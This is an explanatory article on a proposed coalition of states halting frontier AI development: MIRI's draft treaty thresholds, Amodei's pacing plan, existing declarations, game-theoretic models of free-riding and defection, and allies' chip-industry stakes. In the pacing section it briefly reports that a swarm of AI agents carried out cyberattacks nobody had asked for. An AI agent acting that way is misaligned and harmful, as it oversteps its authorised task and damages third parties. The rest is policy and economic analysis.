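# Defection, free-riding and divergent interests among allied members of an AI halt coalition

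## The proposed halt coalition and the groupings that exist today

A halt coalition is a group of states that agree to stop building more capable artificial intelligence (AI) and to hold their own companies to that promise. The idea comes from people who expect further progress to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, and who doubt that anyone could control it. One version would begin with the United States and its allies and then add other states. Members could undermine the coalition by defecting, which means breaking the agreement openly or in secret, or by free-riding, which means enjoying the safety that others' restraint provides while bearing less than their share of the burden. As of December 2026, no halt coalition exists. Governments have signed several declarations about AI, some with the United States and some without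 it, but no signatory has promised to stop any AI development.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. Training uses thousands of specialised chips to process large amounts of data and adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model for users, as when a chatbot answers a question. A halt is an agreed stop to the training and research that would produce stronger general-purpose models. Existing models and narrow AI, such as software that reads medical scans, would stay in service.

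### What a halt would forbid

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty has fifteen articles with commentary. Scher and colleagues describe its numbers as best guesses that negotiators would revise.

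The central rule is a set of compute thresholds, which limit the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that can go into a model.

| Size of the training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, review of code and data, approved techniques only, written consent from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
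| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The ban starts below the scale of training that developers had already reached. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both openly released in 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and because better methods keep producing more capable models from the same amount of computation. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict that before training. The separate limit on further training covers the 50 to 100 models that had crossed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download some of these, so a treaty cannot stop people from running them, but it might stop people from greatly improving them.

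Enforcing a limit on calculations depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each state would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth at 2025 prices) and place it in a facility open to inspection. It would then update its register at least every 90 days. The cut-off of 16 follows from the thresholds of 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, whereas 100,000 would pass the upper one in under three hours. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Chip sales between members would carry a presumption of approval, and sales to non-members a presumption of denial.

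Inspectors would check that the chips in declared facilities were doing inference and not forbidden training. One technique is to connect the chips with slow cabling. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so the data centre could still serve users but could not train a large model. Where no check gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

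The research limits are the most contentious part, and Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They justify the limits by citing an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If that continued, after a little over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP would achieve what had once taken 10^24, and the upper threshold would protect very little. The draft would therefore restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose systems, on ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and on the design and manufacture of improved AI chips, which would bind chipmakers as well as AI laboratories. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted, and the treaty's technical body could authorise larger training runs for purposes it judged safe,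 such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

All this could last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that it would mean forgoing useful AI, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and giving up the American lead. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist.

### Starting with a rival or starting with allies

MIRI's design centres on the United States and China, which would form the initial Executive Council. The council could act only by consensus, and each country could veto the technical body. Other states could join but at first could only recommend amendments; the council might later admit some of them. The staged path that Scher and colleagues sketch also begins with the two powers. Their leaders would make a joint declaration, then the two countries would confidentially disclose information about their most consequential systems, and then they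 would limit training. MIRI's companion essay *The Coalition* (2025) uses the model of a wartime alliance between enemies, like the one that joined Britain and the United States to the Soviet Union against Germany. Fear of a common threat holds such alliances together, and they last about as long as that fear.

A plan that starts with allies reverses the order of the MIRI draft and also removes a check on the leading power. Under the draft, each leading power has a counterpart of similar weight that suspects it and has the right to inspect it. An American-led group would have no such counterpart, and for a time it would face a capable rival outside the group. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Adding allies with few frontier developers would not by itself lengthen that period much.

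Allies could add control over supply. According to the same paper, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print them, and two or three companies dominate the market for specialised memory. Allies who jointly controlled these supplies could slow a country outside the coalition, although China has an emerging supply chain of its own. This is probably the best practical case for beginning with allies, but it also makes the plan depend on continued cooperation between several governments, each with an industry that would like to keep selling. A state that joined mainly because it is an American ally, without sharing the fear of superintelligence, would have a weaker reason to remain once the halt became a burden.

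Under another proposal, middle powers would first sign a binding agreement without the United States or China. It would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. The members would then press the two superpowers to join, using trade restrictions and sanctions that grow harsher as dangerous research advances.

### Pacing among democracies

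The closest thing to an ally-first plan from inside the industry comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading American AI company, and it falls far short of a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that progress had become too fast for safety work to keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for.

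His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they can verify its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such cooperation difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the possible agreements in order of difficulty, from a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, through testing before release, to a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

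Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He hopes to gain a year or two for safety research without losing commercial advantage or the American lead, which the MIRI draft expressly gives up. The two plans share some mechanisms, especially outside inspection. But a government that accepted the second step of Amodei's plan would still expect its companies to train stronger models, only more slowly, so it would not have agreed to a halt.

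### Where governments stand

The United States already leads a technology grouping of friendly states called Pax Silica, which covers the AI supply chain, including minerals, energy and chips. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) dates its start to 12 December 2025, when the United States signed a declaration with Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Israel and Singapore. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan after the June 2026 summit. Bean thinks the initiative is well placed, but reports complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Members do not all want the same thing from it. Bean describes its purpose as sustaining American leadership in critical technologies, while the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026)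 presents the EU's signature as a contribution to Europe's own "tech sovereignty".

Pax Silica's main purpose is not to restrain AI. At the June summit, 35 countries also signed a declaration on AI opportunity, and Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said that governments should not see AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* reported his remark, and also reported that the US Commerce Department had made Anthropic cut off foreign users' access to its newest models that same month.

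Calls for a brake came from elsewhere. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies asked for an international framework able to slow frontier development deliberately, as Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, reported. On 21 September the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), with signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. It has three requests:

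- Companies should accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation.
- Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The signatories at launch included Germany, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea or France. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, sponsored a separate Paris Call for AI Safety in November. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed the Paris Call and promised shutdown mechanisms, though Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, quotes a French safety group that considers it too weak. The September call stayed open for endorsement,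 but its recorded growth is small. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission a day after launch.

When Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said in September that AI development should slow, President Trump pushed back, and ABC News listed the administration's wish to stay ahead of China among the obstacles to a slowdown. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises his terms at a 29 September meeting with technology executives: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Trump and six AI companies signed an accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary text on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The administration did take one step with Beijing, a hotline for reporting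 AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

In November the United States signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, with some of its Pax Silica partners. Early reports, including EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), counted nine governments, but Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists ten, including Singapore, which the earlier count omitted. The signatories undertake to protect sensitive AI technology that would give a hostile power a military or intelligence advantage. The declaration creates five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign a week later, according to 박 (2026) in *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정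 동맹국들과 체결*. On 3 December, however, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still gave the number as ten and noted open questions about funding and monitoring.

The table sorts countries by what they signed. Its Pax Silica column follows the list in The National, which names 20 of the 24 member countries.

| Countries | Pax Silica, June 2026 | September call, at launch | San Francisco Declaration |
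|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Israel, Qatar | Yes | No | Yes |
| Australia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany, Netherlands, Finland, Norway, Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Argentina, Costa Rica, Greece, Philippines, Sweden | Yes | No | No |
| Canada, Spain, Denmark, Ireland, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Moldova, Türkiye, South Africa, Kenya, Bahrain | Not listed | Yes | No |

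Of the seven founders of Pax Silica, only Australia and Singapore signed the September call. Most of the governments that asked for control over frontier AI have little of it themselves, and the country with the most did not sign. The Netherlands is an important exception because it is home to ASML.

None of these texts establishes a halt. The San Francisco Declaration is meant to keep technology from outsiders while its signatories continue building, and the White House accord leaves companies to supervise themselves. The September call goes furthest because it describes states meeting when a model crosses a threshold, but it doesn't oblige anyone to stop training at that point.

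## Why a member gains by continuing while others stop

Even if every ally that signed a halt sincerely preferred a world where everyone stopped to one where everyone raced, each would still have a reason to continue. The safety a halt provides reaches every member, including one that keeps its laboratories running, while the revenue and military advantage from a stronger model go mainly to the country that builds it. Economists call this kind of safety a public good because it is impractical to exclude those who don't contribute to it, and one more beneficiary takes little or nothing from the rest.

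In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not contribute to a shared goal unless someone coerces them or offers each a separate reward for contributing, even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. Small groups do better because one member may care enough to provide some of the shared good alone, but they usually provide less than would be best for the group. Their larger members also tend to carry a disproportionate share of the burden, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. A halt coalition would be a small group of states, so the theory suggests that it might still achieve a halt, but an incomplete one with an uneven burden.

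### Who pays in an alliance

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) explains this lopsidedness with two imaginary countries. Big Atlantis values defence more than Little Atlantis does, and both pay the same price for it. Alone, Big might buy ten units and Little four. Once they are allies, each benefits from whatever the other buys. Big cuts its spending only until the total falls to ten units. That is more than Little would have bought for itself, so Little buys none. The result is less extreme if free protection makes Little feel richer and it spends some of the savings on defence, but Big still bears a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefit.

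They tested the idea on 1964 figures for 14 NATO members. The United States spent 9.0 percent of national product on defence, Denmark 3.3 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. Larger economies tended to spend a larger share, but the relationship was moderate, with a rank correlation of 0.49. Portugal was a clear exception, with the second-smallest economy and the second-highest share, 7.7 percent. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, and its army served that national purpose as well as the alliance.

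Two circumstances weaken the tendency. In all-out war or extreme insecurity, a country may keep up its own effort even when its ally does more, as Britain did between 1941 and 1944 while American strength grew. Allies can also agree in advance what percentage of every additional cost each will pay, as NATO did for shared depots and pipelines. Smaller members then paid a larger share of their income than larger members did, which reversed the usual pattern. But the depots stood in continental Europe and became the property of the host country, so cost-sharing probably doesn't fully explain the reversal.

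This theory fits the running costs of a halt coalition well. A dollar for inspectors or for compensating a chipmaker is equally useful whoever supplies it, so the member that wants the halt most will tend to pay most. Olson and Zeckhauser call a member "larger" if it places a higher absolute value on the shared good. That is usually the richest member, but with AI it might not be, since several smaller allies signed the September call and the United States did not.

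The member that most wants the halt would also have a weak bargaining position. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that an American threat to stop defending Europe unless Europeans paid more would not have been very credible, because carrying it out might have been irreversible and would have hurt the United States too. A government that fears superintelligence has the same problem when it threatens a reluctant ally that it will restart its own training runs.

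### The least willing member

If Belgium fields too few tanks, the United States can field more, but if one ally trains a model that nobody can control, the others cannot make up for it by training even less. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes the rule for goods like restraint as X = min(x₁, x₂, …), where X, the amount available to everyone, equals the smallest individual contribution. No member gains by contributing more than the least willing one, because the excess adds nothing to X.

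Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city wall to compare the two cases. Each builder i values success at vᵢ and has a cost of cᵢ per unit of effort. If the wall's strength depends on the builders' total effort, the builder with the highest ratio of vᵢ to cᵢ does all the work and the rest do nothing. If the city's safety depends on the wall's lowest point, because an attacker will cross there, the builder with the lowest ratio sets the height and everyone else matches it.

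Several things follow for a halt:

- There is less free-riding of the ordinary kind, because nobody can lean on another's effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found as much in experiments, although their subjects did not have an industry to protect.
- Expectations matter a great deal. Any common level of effort up to the least willing member's limit can persist, including zero, because a member that expects others to carry on sees its own restraint as wasted. If one member moves first and the others can see it, they have reason to match it up to that limit.
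- Where costs differ, each new member may turn out to be the weakest yet. Leaving a capable state out does not solve this, since its laboratories can cause the disaster from outside the coalition.

A member without advanced chips, engineers or the money to obtain them cannot undo the halt unless it lets somebody else build a data centre on its territory. For example, Moldova signed the September call, but if it joined a halt and later renounced it, the danger would hardly change. So the danger depends on the least restrained of the members able to build frontier AI.

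The incentive to defect for gain matters more than the weakest-link problem. In the weakest-link case, the member that does least saves itself some work but gains nothing from its allies' greater efforts. A country that goes on training while its allies stop could take their customers and researchers, and could gain a lead it would not have had in an open race. Its temptation therefore grows as the others comply. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *Why cooperate?*, a book on global public goods by the economist Barrett, covers mutual restraint in its own chapter, separate from weakest links. Both models seem necessary for understanding a halt, because everybody's safety depends on the weakest link and a capable member might not want to stay stopped.

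### A worked example

An illustrative calculation shows how large the temptation can be. The numbers are invented, in arbitrary units. A member continues if

g > qL + d(F + s)

Here g is the member's gain from continuing, q is the extra chance of disaster that its work creates, and L is its own loss if disaster comes. The chance that others detect the work is d. If they do, the member incurs a penalty F and loses s, a payment it received for compliance.

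Let g = 20, q = 1 percent, L = 1,000 and d = 0.5. The member's expected loss from disaster, qL, is 10, which is half its gain, so it continues if no penalty or payment is at stake. To stop it, the expected loss from being detected, d(F + s), must be at least 10. Since the chance of detection is one half, F + s must be at least 20.

In a coalition of five members with the same L, one member's decision to continue brings it 20 and adds 50 to the five members' combined expected losses. If all five reason the same way and continue, each gains 20 but faces roughly a 5 percent chance of disaster, an expected loss of about 50, and so ends up about 30 worse off than under the halt. Each member judged the danger correctly but ignored the other four's losses when deciding.

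Changing only the member's estimate of the risk gives the following:

| Added chance of disaster, q | Expected loss to the member | Expected loss to all five | F + s needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 | 150 | None |
| 1% | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 5 | 38 |

Restraining a sceptical ally therefore takes almost twice as large a package as restraining a moderately worried one, and a package of 20 that holds the worried ally will not hold the sceptical one. With these figures, a member that puts q above 2 percent stops voluntarily. Between 0.4 and 2 percent, it is a free-rider in the strict sense, because by its own estimate the group loses more than the member gains. Below 0.4 percent, it believes that its work leaves the five better off on balance. It will see a penalty as an attempt by nervous allies to take away something valuable, and appeals to the common interest won't move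 it, because it believes it is already serving that interest.

Allies could agree on how dangerous superintelligence is and still reach different values of q, because q measures only the risk a member adds. If a rival outside the coalition is already building superintelligence, a member can argue that its own laboratories add little risk, and every other member can argue the same. This may be the most awkward feature of a halt that begins with allies alone. Disagreement over L has the same effect as disagreement over q, because only their product enters the formula.

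Detection matters as much as the size of the penalty. If d falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the F + s needed rises from 20 to 100 at q = 1 percent, and from 38 to 190 at q = 0.1 percent. The formula also assumes that a member keeps its whole gain after the others catch it. Detecting the project early enough to stop it would reduce both g and q, and a smaller penalty would then be enough.

### Agreements that have to enforce themselves

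A court could impose F inside a country, but no court has that power between countries. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett) concludes that a treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that each state must prefer to stay in and comply, given how the others would respond. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) presents two models of such treaties and finds that they can achieve little when many countries share the resource. A coalition limited to the few states able to build frontier AI would at least avoid having so many members.

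Barrett distinguishes complying with a treaty from taking part in it. A state can usually give notice, withdraw and then legally do what the treaty had forbidden. So the penalty has to deter leaving as well as cheating, and he argues that a credible penalty large enough to deter leaving will also deter cheating. Such a penalty is hard to make credible because punishment usually hurts the states that carry it out, and larger punishments hurt them more. He therefore concludes that cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the largest gains, a result he calls depressing, because those cases call for the stiffest penalties.

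Negotiators who foresee free-riding may instead write a weak treaty, which all members join and comply with because it requires little of them. An AI agreement could fail this way if it set its compute threshold above any training run its members planned, since they could all comply without changing their plans.

Repeated dealings offer another way to enforce an agreement. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, describes the usual condition in words: states must care enough about future payoffs, and think future dealings likely enough, for the threat of retaliation to deter cheating. Political scientists call this the shadow of the future. To put it exactly, let R be a member's yearly payoff when all comply, T its payoff in a year when it alone defects, and P its yearly payoff once everyone has abandoned the agreement, with T greater than R and R greater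 than P. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that it gives to next year relative to this one. Complying for ever is worth R/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth T now and P in every later year, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With R = 10, T = 14 and P = 4, the right-hand side is 0.4. A member that values next year at least 40 percent as much as this year will comply, because one year of a higher payoff does not make up for many years of lower payoffs.

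Relying on the threat of future punishment to sustain an agreement has problems even in ordinary diplomacy. Fearon shows that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach, since states that expect to live with the terms for decades have reason to hold out for better ones. A halt might well last that long. Barrett adds that states can renegotiate after a defection. The remaining members may be better off forgiving the defector than carrying out the punishment, and a would-be defector can predict this. With three or more parties, it may be impossible to design a treaty that sustains full cooperation.

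AI poses a more basic problem because the condition assumes that the others can still retaliate next year. Suppose instead that a single defection has a chance w of bringing a permanent lead worth V in every later year, and otherwise leads back to P. The defector's average later payoff is then wV + (1 − w)P. Once this reaches R, the defector does better this year and no worse afterwards, so no δ below 1 can sustain the agreement. With the earlier numbers and V = 15, this happens when w reaches about 55 percent. Greater patience then doesn't help, because a patient government also places a high value on a permanent lead.

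### What verification changes

Whether an agreement can survive then depends on how large w is and on how much members fear the race that a breach would restart. Both enter the argument of Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They propose attaching a secure processor to AI chips, which could prove to outsiders what a chip had been used for or refuse forbidden work. Their stability model has two equal blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, winning a race is worth U, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. If c is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, the agreement is stable when

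U × (1 − c) × w < 1

The left side is the expected value of defecting first. Aarne and Petrie take U = 1.5 and c = 10 percent, which makes defection unattractive if w is below 0.74. Verification can keep w near one half, because a bloc that learns of a breach quickly can resume its own development before the defector has built much of a lead. At w = 0.5, defecting is worth about 0.68, well below 1.

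The result depends heavily on U, as they acknowledge. At U = 2 the limit on w drops to about 0.56, and it takes a catastrophe risk of around a third to restore the earlier limit. They also state that cooperation is stable at any w if c exceeds 1/U. This seems to be a mistake, because their inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U, which is one third when U is 1.5. They do not rely on this rule, since a state with an enormous lead could slow down and make its project safer without losing that lead.

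Other simplifications matter more for a halt. The model treats conquest by a rival as no better than extinction, which makes racing look worse than it would to some governments. It also assumes that any detected breach ends the agreement and restarts the race. But a frightened government would want to resume the race least of all, so the threat to restart it has the same weakness as the American threat to abandon NATO. If the others hesitated, the defector's lead would grow, and w would grow with it.

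Aarne and Petrie think that chips which only report their use would probably make for a more stable agreement than chips which block forbidden work. A state that secretly learned to defeat the blocks could race ahead while its rivals' chips were still locked. With reporting, however, every member keeps a large stock of unrestricted computing power, so the agreement could collapse into a very fast race. Reporting would also fail if a short burst of forbidden work could bring a decisive advantage. In April 2025 they judged this implausible because, with near-real-time checks, the work would have to finish in perhaps hours. In September 2026 Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, which casts some doubt on that judgement but does not imply that the work could finish in hours.

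An American-led coalition would also differ from two equal blocs because the United States would enter it ahead, with a high w before it had broken any rule. If it put its chance of winning a race at 80 percent and U at 1.5, the inequality would hold only if it also put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a trailing party could offer the leader concessions to make the agreement worth more to it. Most allies have almost no chance of winning such a race, so their temptation is g, the ordinary business their companies would give up.

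## What each partner would lose

South Korea's ordinary business at stake is semiconductors, which now make up more than half of its exports. In November 2026, they accounted for $62.98 billion of its $121.64 billion in exports, according to the government figures in Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026). Semiconductor exports were more than three and a half times their level a year earlier, mainly because AI data centres need so much memory.

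An ally could lose hardware sales, returns on data centres it has already built, or the hope of owning a frontier developer. How much it loses depends heavily on the terms of the halt. If inference continued, the owner of a finished data centre might lose fairly little, while the company that expected to equip the next one could lose most of its growth.

### Suppliers of chips and machines

AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked beside the processor so that data reach it quickly. Data centres also buy ordinary server memory and flash storage in bulk. The Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix are among the largest makers of all three. Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) reports that Samsung made an operating profit of 107.4 trillion won (about $80 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, including 106.5 trillion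 from semiconductors. SK hynix (2026) announced an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion.

Not all of this money comes from AI. Samsung's memory revenue for the same quarter, 140.7 trillion won (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*), includes sales of chips for phones and personal computers. But AI has raised the price of those chips too, because manufacturers have shifted production to HBM and have less ordinary memory to sell. The contract price of one standard memory chip rose from $45 in July to $51 in November (박, 2026, *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다*). Korea's other exports grew by 35 percent over the year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*, but semiconductors account for about three-quarters of the total increase.

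The Korean government knows that the country depends heavily on semiconductors. Yonhap's *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026) reports that the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, promised to develop other sources of growth. But new industries take years to build, and a halt might come sooner.

Taiwan's exposure comes mostly from TSMC, which manufactures the processors that Nvidia and others design. Its third-quarter revenue was $46.7 billion. High-performance computing accounted for 68 percent of that, or about $32 billion, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. This category also includes processors for personal computers and ordinary servers, so the figure overstates the AI share. Smartphones accounted for another 21 percent. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the company's record profit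 to demand for AI. TSMC expects its revenue to grow about 44 percent in 2026 and plans 13 new plants in Taiwan and five or six elsewhere, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*.

The Dutch stake is mainly in ASML's lithography machines. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) reports third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion. ASML expects €44 billion to €45 billion for the whole year, and some customers have already expressed interest in machines for 2029 and 2030, according to 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026).

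Japan's stake is spread over more companies. Tokyo Electron, which makes other equipment for chip factories, forecast an 87 percent rise in annual operating profit to 1.17 trillion yen ($7.4 billion), according to Reuters' *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns* (2026). In *TEL sees 90% profit surge as AI chip demand stays strong*, Chiang (2026) links the forecast to chipmakers' faster spending on AI capacity. Both Tokyo Electron and ASML also sell to China, which is a separate dispute. Kioxia, which makes flash memory, expects its net profit for April to December to be 24 times the previous year's, according to *Kioxia Holdings' April-Dec. Net Profit Projected to Surge 24-Fold* (2026). Japanese companies also supply most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating chipmakers spread on silicon before printing a pattern.

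A halt could also ruin Japan's Rapidus at an early stage. The company was founded in 2022 with heavy state support and planned to begin mass production of 2-nanometre chips in 2027. TSMC could survive a slump on phone chips and on factories that have already earned back their cost, but Rapidus has few customers and might not survive one without a further rescue.

### Why new orders would fall first

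A data centre earns money from all the chips it has, but a chipmaker earns money only when somebody adds or replaces one. Hardware sales can therefore collapse while AI use keeps growing.

As an illustration, suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power, and in a year it adds 60 units and replaces 20 that have worn out. Chipmakers sell 80 units that year. If a halt leaves every chip running but cuts the yearly addition to 10, chipmakers sell 30 units, including the 20 replacements, a fall of more than 60 percent.

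The drop would be deeper at first if data centres moved their training chips to inference. If 40 of the 100 units had been training frontier models and the other 60 had been running inference, demand for inference growing by 30 percent a year would take almost two years to fill all 100. Until then, chipmakers would sell little except replacements.

Companies that equip chip factories would fare even worse, because chipmakers buy most new machines to produce more. If a chipmaker's sales fell from 80 units to 30, it would have idle factories and little reason to expand for years. Servicing would offset part of ASML's loss, since maintaining and upgrading machines that customers already owned brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter, or 28 percent of its sales. Sales of photoresist should hold up better than sales of machines, because factories use it up on every wafer.

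The size of this effect depends on how quickly inference would grow without better models, which nobody knows. Businesses are still finding uses for the models they have, which could keep orders coming for several years. But customers may be buying so much computing power partly because they expect each new model to do more than the last. The suppliers' sales figures are not enough to resolve this, because the same processors and memory can serve both training and inference.

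A broader halt would cost suppliers more. Under the MIRI draft's limits on chip development, TSMC could keep making its current AI processors but not their successors. It could still develop finer manufacturing processes for phone chips, but with fewer customers to share the expense. The draft's presumption against selling AI chips to non-members would hurt Korea in particular if China stayed outside. Korea's exports of all goods in November were $30.6 billion to China and $26.2 billion to the United States, according to Yonhap.

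### How much of the boom a halt would take away

The current memory shortage gives Korea some protection. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that SK hynix told analysts in October that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply and that it had in effect sold its memory output through 2029. Taken literally, this means demand could halve and the company would still sell everything it made. That is probably too optimistic, since buyers in a shortage often ask for more than they need.

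Prices would fall in any case. SK hynix's quarterly revenue of 104.6 trillion won and profit of 83.3 trillion imply costs of about 21 trillion. If its prices halved and its volume stayed the same, its profit would drop by more than 60 percent to about 31 trillion, which is still almost three times the profit of about 11 trillion a year earlier. A halt of this severity would take away most of a windfall but leave the company in good health. Korean voters and shareholders might not see it that way, because they would compare the result with what they now expect. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that the company plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026 and expects the shortage to last through 2030.

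Long-term contracts would shift part of Korea's loss to the companies that buy its memory. SK hynix has signed agreements with 14 large customers, including the main cloud companies, for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. The agreements usually run for five years and include deposits and an agreed price range. If they stayed in force during a halt, the cloud companies would be paying for memory they no longer needed. If governments cancelled them, the loss would return to Korea, along with a claim for compensation.

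An ally would also expect to lose less from a halt if it thought this business would soon shrink anyway. 高 (2026), in *白宫欲推“本土化”，地方选举却亮红灯*, cites estimates by the insurer Allianz Trade that AI supplies about a quarter of the Asia-Pacific region's economic growth and that Asia accounts for more than 65 percent of the exports used to build AI infrastructure. But the customers are largely American, and American politics could reduce their orders even without a halt. In November's elections, voters supported limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots. Allianz Trade estimates that about a third of the planned new capacity in the United States is at risk of a pause, although it expects most of that capacity to be built late or in another state.

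### Hosts and investors in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia buy AI hardware and sell little of it. They hope to earn money from computing once oil earns less. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power, as much as several large power stations produce. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls G42, the company leading the project, the UAE's "national AI champion". At the centre of the campus is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. Its first 200 megawatts were due to start running in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

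Those 200 megawatts are 4 percent of the planned campus, and the rest is largely an ambition. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants AI services to become an export business for the UAE. A halt would permit inference, so the finished part could keep earning money by selling the output of existing models. It might earn more per chip if the coalition also limited the production of new chips. But if American companies used their idle training chips for inference, the price of computing would fall and the UAE would earn less. Either way, the case for building the rest of the campus would be weaker.

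Saudi Arabia has even more of its programme still to build. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes the plans of Humain, the state-backed Saudi AI company. In November 2025 Humain said it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data centre in partnership with it. The programme that Humain and Nvidia announced in October 2026 is much smaller, at around 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, with large-scale deployment from mid-2027. If a halt came soon, Saudi Arabia would lose much of what it hopes to build but relatively little equipment.

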